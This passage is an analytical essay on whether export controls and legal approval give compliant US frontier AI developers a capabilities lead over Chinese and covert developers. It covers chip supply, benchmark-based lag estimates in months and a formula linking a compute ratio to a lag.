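# Does legitimacy give compliant AI developers a capabilities advantage?

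## The claim and what legitimacy means here

### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To build one, a developer uses specialised chips to train it on vast amounts of text, code and images, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the data well. Further training gives it particular skills. The work takes computing power (compute), money, researchers and data.

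Compute is AI developers' largest expense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts hardware at 47 to 64 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff at 29 to 49 per cent and energy at 2 to 6 per cent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

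Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its mid-2026 tally, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Analysts usually measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e available at the end of 2025.

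### Why a few companies control the chips

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading designers of these chips, and they all depend on the same factories. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists three main components: logic wafers, the silicon that does the arithmetic; advanced packaging, which joins the pieces together; and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. TSMC of Taiwan makes the wafers and does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the memory market, and Epoch AI describes all three as effectively sold out. TSMC in turn relies on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

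Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each item under nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. A government with influence over those firms can decide who gets advanced chips, and the United States has used its influence to do so.

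### Export controls, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The listing did not by itself stop a factory in Taiwan from making Huawei's chips. So in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the department widened its "foreign direct product" rule to cover any firm, anywhere, that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

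The October 2022 rules extended restrictions from named companies to a whole country. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's auditors, exporters now needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or the machines that make advanced chips. Officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse a licence unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. A few weeks earlier, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had announced the thinking behind the rules. The United States had long aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but would now aim for as large a lead as possible.

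The 2022 US export rules blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with chip-to-chip links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the Commerce Department began testing chips by total processing performance and performance density, which blocked the A800 and H800 too. The next month Nvidia announced another chip for China, the H20. All these rules restricted where chips could go. Remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad, stayed largely unrestricted, and the US government was still writing rules about it in November 2026.

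### The claim and who relies on it

The strongest form of the claim is that developers who accept the rules will build better models sooner than those who reject them, and will stay ahead for as long as the rules depend on their lead. The argument is that compliant developers can openly raise money, hire, buy or rent chips and obtain data, and the others cannot. If that is right, a government can regulate its own laboratories without letting worse developers take the lead.

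*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international framework in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep chips and cloud computing from states that don't join. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe says the power to exclude "undergirds the whole agreement". That power depends on the large share of the chip supply chain held by the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, which contributed more than 90 per cent of its value according to 2024 figures. O'Keefe acknowledges that China's attempt to build its own supply chain is a weak point.

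Belfield applies the same idea to companies as well as states. A government would let only developers who submit to oversight gather the chips for a frontier run, and a treaty would let only states with certified regulation import advanced chips. The argument depends on frontier runs being expensive. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so regulators would have only five or ten companies to watch. Belfield acknowledges that this assumes capability will keep increasing with compute. The proposals become "much less motivating" if scaling stalls, or if better algorithms or training spread across many sites make big clusters unnecessary.

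The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a fraction of what leading models already use. Because compliant developers would stand still, the argument is that a lack of chips would slow outsiders enough for the coalition to find and stop them, rather than that compliant developers would stay ahead. The team adds that an outsider's stock of chips would shrink with time as they wear out and age.

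Scher and colleagues estimate how long a pause would last if the coalition were too small. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the lag, the number of months by which one developer trails another, and measuring it properly takes more care. But they already show that the lag depends heavily on which outsider is being considered.

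### Two kinds of approval

The word "sanctioned" obscures this difference because it can mean approved or penalised. MIRI's post uses both senses within a few paragraphs, describing training that nobody has authorised as "unsanctioned" and North Korea as a state under "crippling sanctions". The larger problem is that "legitimate" doesn't specify who gives the approval, and two different authorities matter.

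Home approval is permission, or at least tolerance, from the state where the developer is based. It gives the developer access to local capital, staff, data and customers. Supplier approval is permission to buy or rent advanced chips and cloud services, granted by the states that control them, chiefly the United States. A developer can have one without the other. DeepSeek, for example, operates legally in China but cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Supplier approval also varies in degree. A US rule of January 2025, which the next administration rescinded, sorted the world into 18 close partners exempt from licensing, a large middle group with caps on computing power, and a last group, including China, Russia and North Korea, that could expect refusal.

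Combining the two kinds of approval gives four kinds of developer.

| Kind of developer | Home approval | Supplier approval | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully licensed | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Barred | Yes | Restricted or none | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai |
| In a sanctioned state | Usually, often with state backing | None, and little access to foreign finance or trade | A laboratory in Russia, Iran or North Korea |
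| Covert | None, or given in secret | None for its real purpose | A hidden project that breaks a domestic ban or a treaty |

Barred developers and those in sanctioned states both lack chips, but a barred developer can still sell abroad and raise foreign money. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of China's smaller AI companies, raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings allow a first comparison with OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Over twelve-month periods that began in the second half of that year, Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million, so OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Chip controls explain only some of the gap, since both firms are also young and have little revenue.

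### What legal standing does for a firm

Economists have studied what a business loses by operating illegally. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), Reuter examined illegal bookmaking, moneylending and lotteries in New York through police files, confiscated records and interviews. He found mostly small firms, many of them marginal and short-lived, rather than the Mafia monopolies described in popular accounts.

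Reuter's essay *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985) explains why illegal firms tend to stay small. An illegal firm cannot take a broken contract to court, the police may seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone who works there risks arrest. Because any employee can trade information for leniency, the owner splits the work among small groups that know little, and gives up economies of scale. Borrowing is even harder because the firm has no audited books to show a lender and no court will help the lender recover collateral. Careful, profitable operators cannot prove that they are good risks, so lenders charge everyone the rate for the worst risks and the good risks stop borrowing. The firm can grow only out of its own profits, and Reuter thinks this may shape illegal markets more than anything else.

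Lack of access to bank finance hurts some illegal businesses more than others. A heroin importer may double the firm's capital in one successful deal and have little need for a bank. The operator of an illegal lottery needs one much more, because the business must hold a reserve of perhaps six months' gross earnings. Reuter expects illegality to harm industries with high fixed costs the most, and frontier AI is an extreme case. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, which no developer could save up from covert sales.

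Informal firms, which sell lawful goods but do not register or pay tax, look similar. In *Informality and Development*, La Porta and Shleifer (2014) report from World Bank surveys in poor countries that the average formal firm employed 126 people and the average informal firm 4. Informal firms added about a fifth as much value per worker as formal ones. Among their owners, 44 per cent named finance as the main obstacle, compared with 19 per cent of formal firms' owners.

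Yet La Porta and Shleifer doubt that legal status is the reason formal firms do better. When researchers in Sri Lanka offered informal firms two months' typical profit to register, half of those eligible did so. Profits were higher afterwards, but largely because a few firms grew a lot. Who ran the firm seemed to matter more. In the surveys, 76 per cent of formal firms had a manager with a college degree, against 7 per cent of informal ones. Able people start legal firms, and those firms do well for reasons other than registration. Similarly, today's leading AI developers all have both kinds of approval, but that alone does not show that approval put them ahead.

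The analogy with illegal firms has a more basic flaw, because a state can provide nearly everything on Reuter's list. Chinese laboratories can use courts, banks and auditors, and MiniMax and Z.ai have published accounts, which an illegal lottery could not show an investor. A government that runs a covert project can fund it from the budget without a lender, and North Korea built nuclear weapons while under sanctions. But a state cannot remove the burden of secrecy, since a project hidden from foreign inspectors must still limit who knows about it. Reuter's account therefore applies almost completely to a private group hiding from its own government, but hardly at all to a barred developer. If DeepSeek is at a disadvantage, the cause must lie mostly abroad, above all in its access to chips.

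### What would count against the claim

The claim is about how far Chinese models lag and why, so a good Chinese model does not refute it. A lag that shrank while the controls stayed tight would be strong evidence against it. So would signs that barred developers can still rent, smuggle or make the chips they need at a price they can afford.

The lead might also be cheap to copy. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower who learns what worked can in principle skip much of that search. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. If followers can avoid most of the cost, legal access to ten times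 the compute gives much less than a tenfold advantage.

Compliance also has disadvantages. MIRI's team concedes that less careful firms outside an agreement could undercut those inside it, and that a few researchers moving abroad could give an outside project a disproportionate boost. The claim fails if these losses outweigh the gains from approval.

How long a lead must last depends on the proposal. A few months may be enough for a regulator to test a model before its release. Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence, possibly for decades. A lead of six months or two years would be too short for that, so their agreement provides for sabotage and the seizure of hardware as well as export controls.

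## Measuring a lead in months

One developer's lag behind another is how many months earlier the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match what the leader has today. The forward-looking gap matters more to a regulator relying on a lead, but it is a forecast, so nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

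Laboratories release models every few months, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. Analysts therefore either place it between the nearest higher- and lower-scoring US models, or fit trend lines through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The backward lag grows by a month for every month without a new Chinese release, so measuring it on launch day makes the follower look closer than measuring it between releases would.

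### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a lead in months requires a scale that stays useful as models improve. Single benchmarks don't, because models soon score close to 100 per cent on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on several of them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder.

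The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model gets a capability, θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, d, which is the capability needed to score 50 per cent, and a slope, s, for how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is σ(s(θ − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure picks all the values together to bring expected scores as close as possible to real ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

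On this scale, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Critics object to measuring all capabilities on a single scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions. This affects a lag in months less than a gap in points, because stretching the scale changes the distance from 140 to 150 but not the date when a model first passed 140. Uncertainty about individual scores is a bigger problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September 2025, with an interval from 140 to 153, and at 14 points a year that interval covers almost a year of progress.

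### Newer estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each field equal weight. V4 scored 800 on the combined scale, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4's.

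On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics contests, scoring 96 or 97 per cent on each. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, even unintentionally, but can hardly do so with a private one. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, a larger gap than its published benchmarks suggested.

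The choice of tests mattered again in July 2026, when the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and its stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

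K3's estimated lag depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, scaling01 put K3 about a month and a half behind. From the first results, scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 months using trend lines.

| Date | Who estimated | What they compared | Lag in months |
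|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, own assessment | 3 to 6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 (trend 6.1) |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 (trend 2.9) |

In late November 2026, it was disputed whether the lag was growing or shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). This warning is a forecast and should not replace the measurements in the table, but recent scores give some reason to take it seriously. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI's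 GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the ECI by September. That is about ten points above K3's preliminary score, or nine months of progress at the recent rate. Newer Chinese models will have closed part of that distance.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent in October. These percentages don't convert into months. Scores capped at 100 bunch together near the top, which is why V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 34 points behind on PortBench.

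The lag also differs by skill. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best US models did so in about 20 cases. Two months later, in a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited a US developer's finding that a new open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, built complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody can assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity any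 more. Five months is an ordinary lag by the other measures here, so their alarm is mostly about how little protection such a lag gives when the capability is dangerous and the follower publishes it.

### Models the public has not seen

All these figures compare released models, and laboratories often have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April, for selected users only. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and expects a Chinese model to match it around March 2027 if the Chinese trend continues. That is a forward gap of 11 months from the announcement, about twice the backward gap for K3.

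The date from which a lead is counted can matter as much as the scores. Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, five months after OpenAI put o3, a slightly higher-scoring model, on sale. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and counting from then makes the lag nine months. Comparing a Chinese release with an American internal model would overstate the American lead, since Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models. It is fair to compare releases with releases or internal models with internal models, but outsiders can only compare releases.

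### From compute to months

To estimate the lag a chip shortage would cause, researchers combine hardware and software into one measure, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

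Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year. A follower has the same algorithms but only 1/R of the leader's compute. If the leader has E × gᵗ at time t, the follower has E × gᵗ / R. Let L be the lag in years, so that the follower now has what the leader had L years ago:

gᵗ / R = gᵗ⁻ᴸ, so gᴸ = R, and therefore L = ln R / ln g.

With R = 8 and g = 12, the lag is ln 8 / ln 12 = 0.84 years, or about 10 months. Doubling R adds ln 2 / ln 12 years, or about 3.3 months, whether R goes from 8 to 16 or from 80 to 160.

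The current value of g is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly gain from software, and it is uncertain mostly because of the software gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold from falling prices, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside a fourfold guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. With a threefold software gain, fivefold growth in compute gives g = 15 and fourfold growth gives g = 12. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

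MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate, finding that the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. This is arguably the right measure for a follower, who only has to repeat what somebody else has done. But the figure probably includes the benefit of training on stronger models' outputs, and the capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis index, which favors short coding tasks.

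| Growth in effective compute (g) | Lag if R = 8 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 100 | Added by each doubling of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (compute grows only as fast as chip sales, 2.5×; algorithms 3×) | 12 months | 14 months | 27 months | 4.1 months |
| 12 (compute 4×, algorithms 3×) | 10 months | 11 months | 22 months | 3.3 months |
| 15 (compute 5×, algorithms 3×) | 9 months | 10 months | 20 months | 3.1 months |
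| 300 (compute 5×, catch-up algorithms 60×) | 4 months | 5 months | 10 months | 1.5 months |

R is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said US laboratories have 10 to 100 times more compute than Chinese ones. At g = 15, ratios of 10 to 100 predict a lag of 10 to 20 months. The measured lag of five to eight months corresponds to an R between about 3 and 6, so Chinese laboratories are closer behind than their compute budgets suggest.

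The difference could come from the rule's assumptions that both sides use the same algorithms and differ only in compute, neither of which is quite true. xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Grok 3 and DeepSeek about 4 × 10²⁴ on R1, nearly 90 times less. The two models came out a month apart in early 2025 with almost the same ECI score, 138.7 and 139.3. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. Some innovations, however, give bigger gains at larger scale, which favours the leader. The rule also assumes that a follower can copy an improvement immediately, but a new training run might take three months even if the follower knows exactly what to do.

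Even so, a developer's lead grows only with the logarithm of its compute advantage. At g = 15, it needs 225 times its rival's compute to stay two years ahead. The rule gives the only available estimate of the lag for a sanctioned state or a covert project, because nobody can test their models. If such a project could keep up with everyone else's algorithms, it would lag by about 20 months with a hundredth of the leader's compute and about 31 months with a thousandth.

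### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first model of this type, four months earlier. US technology stocks then lost about $1 trillion in value after R1's release (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). If a company without access to Nvidia's best chips could do this cheaply, the advantage of legal access looked small.

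Much of the alarm came from the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek had reported in December 2024 for V3, the general-purpose model underneath R1. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, roughly 10 to 23 per cent, the whole effort used $25 million to $58 million of compute. That is still cheap, but it is four to ten times the headline figure.

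Epoch AI estimates that R1's training used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculates that o1's used 4 × 10²⁵, so R was about 10. The rule predicts a lag of ten months, but the actual lag was four, probably because reasoning models were a new idea. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, several laboratories reproduced it within months, some with several times less training compute. R1 also did not test the controls at full strength, because the 2022 rules had still allowed exports of the H800.

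The lead then grew again. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put China three to six months behind in May 2025. In December, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 on the ECI against 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of about eight months at the usual rate of progress. CAISI estimated the same gap for V4 the following April. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said that the gap "may be widening". Kimi K3 narrowed it again in July 2026. A breakthrough that others can copy seems to narrow the gap for a while, until the difference in compute widens it again.

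### What else explains the lead

A seven-month lag between American and Chinese laboratories does not show that legitimacy gives a seven-month advantage. Both groups have home approval, so comparing them can reveal only the effect of supplier approval, which is mixed up with the other differences between the two countries. The United States has the deepest capital markets, the companies that design the best AI chips, and the laboratories that many of the strongest researchers want to join. Egypt Independent reports that experts list restricted chips and limited capital as separate constraints on Chinese developers.

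The French company Mistral AI has both kinds of approval, and its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025. In the same month, an updated R1 model from DeepSeek, a barred developer, scored 141.8. That is a lead of about six months, and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap. This compares only one pair of companies, and Mistral was aiming for a mid-sized model, but it shows that approval alone doesn't produce a frontier laboratory.

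The rule helps separate the part of a lag caused by restrictions from the rest. Suppose the compute ratio R is the product of M, the ratio that would remain if the follower could buy chips freely, and A, the extra ratio that restrictions cause. Since ln R = ln M + ln A, the months due to each factor add up to the total lag. If R = 10 and g = 15, the lag is ten months. If free access would only double the follower's compute, because money is the tighter limit, restrictions account for three of those months. If it would increase the follower's compute fivefold, they account for seven. The measured lag is the same in both cases, so only evidence about prices, budgets and chip supplies can distinguish them.

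Comparing dates before and after a new control doesn't settle the question either. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had changed little over time, which would explain why the capability gap had also changed little. Both gaps could have stayed stable because the controls were doing nothing, or because Chinese companies had been relying on stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips while the controls gradually tightened. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap may widen in the near term, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips and Chinese ones wait for domestic production to catch up. Under the rule, a widening from tenfold to twentyfold would add about three months to the lag.

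## Compute by legal routes: chips and rented cloud

Chip supply is easier to measure than most other differences between American and Chinese developers, but a developer's chips often belong to another company, and the contracts showing who uses them are private.

### How the leading US laboratories get their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Cloud companies buy the chips, build the data centres and find the electricity, so a young developer doesn't have to raise the tens of billions of dollars that a large data centre costs up front. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a cloud company that specialises in AI chips), and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic, so some of their investment comes back to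 them as rent.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google has about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, so Anthropic has a large source of compute that doesn't depend on Nvidia.

Only part of this compute reaches the laboratories, because cloud companies have many other customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with about 16 million H100e at US cloud companies and has about 11 million left after subtracting what US frontier laboratories use there. This implies that the laboratories together use about 5 million.

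A laboratory's spending gives a rough idea of its share. Renting one B300, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 an hour in late October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The B300 can be compared with the H100 by total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in US export rules. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 54,000. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. One B300 is therefore equivalent to about 3.4 H100s, which puts the rent at around $2.25 an hour per H100 equivalent (H100e).

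At that price, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would be enough to rent about 2 million H100e for the quarter. The true figure could be higher, because large customers usually pay less than the market price, or lower, because some of the money probably went on things other than chips. Two million is also within Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, so it is a reasonable working figure for one fully licensed developer.

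### Chips the United States has let China buy

A barred developer can use three kinds of compute without breaking US export rules: foreign chips that those rules allow, Chinese chips, and chips rented abroad. The best public count of all three is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It uses Epoch AI's sales data for foreign chips, and its total is about 460,000 H100 equivalents.

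| Chip | When China could buy it | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got only about twice the compute, because the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. This makes the H20 a poor chip for training. It is better suited to serving models to users, because a chip doing that spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and the H20's memory is very fast. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for this work. A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) therefore understates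 how much Chinese companies can serve, though it is a fairer guide to how much they can train.

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China. It allowed them again that summer, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip and few orders followed. Washington then opened the way for the H200, which is from the same generation as the H100 and has the same arithmetic speed but more memory. The H20 has about a sixth of the H200's power, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formalized the change. It now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS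 2026).

King reports a cap of 75,000 H200s per customer. A company that bought its full allowance would gain about a third as much compute as all of China got from H20s, or about 4 per cent of the working figure for Anthropic's compute.

Few H200s seem to have arrived. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites Reuters reports that officials repeatedly stalled, reviewed or narrowed sales after Washington had approved them. The Chinese government was also wary. Many Chinese commentators argued against making the country's AI depend on a chip whose supply Washington could cut off at any time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes shipments held at the border. A Chinese developer therefore needs permission from both governments to import chips, and in 2026 it could not count on getting it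 from either.

### Huawei's chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made AI chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made about 700,000 of that total, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu made most of the rest.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would therefore have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent using the high end of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 per cent for 2026, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes 2 million chips.

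Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version with the fastest memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia, but about the same memory bandwidth from either company. Huawei's chips are therefore a much worse bargain for training than for serving users. The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

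Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output, half of the 1.5 million chips will use slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT, and 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled. Most of those chips are an older model, the 910C, which is faster than the 950 on paper. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of Huawei's compute for the year. TSMC also reportedly made many of the processors inside the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile runs out in 2026, so Huawei's recent growth is faster than it could sustain without foreign parts.

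### Renting abroad

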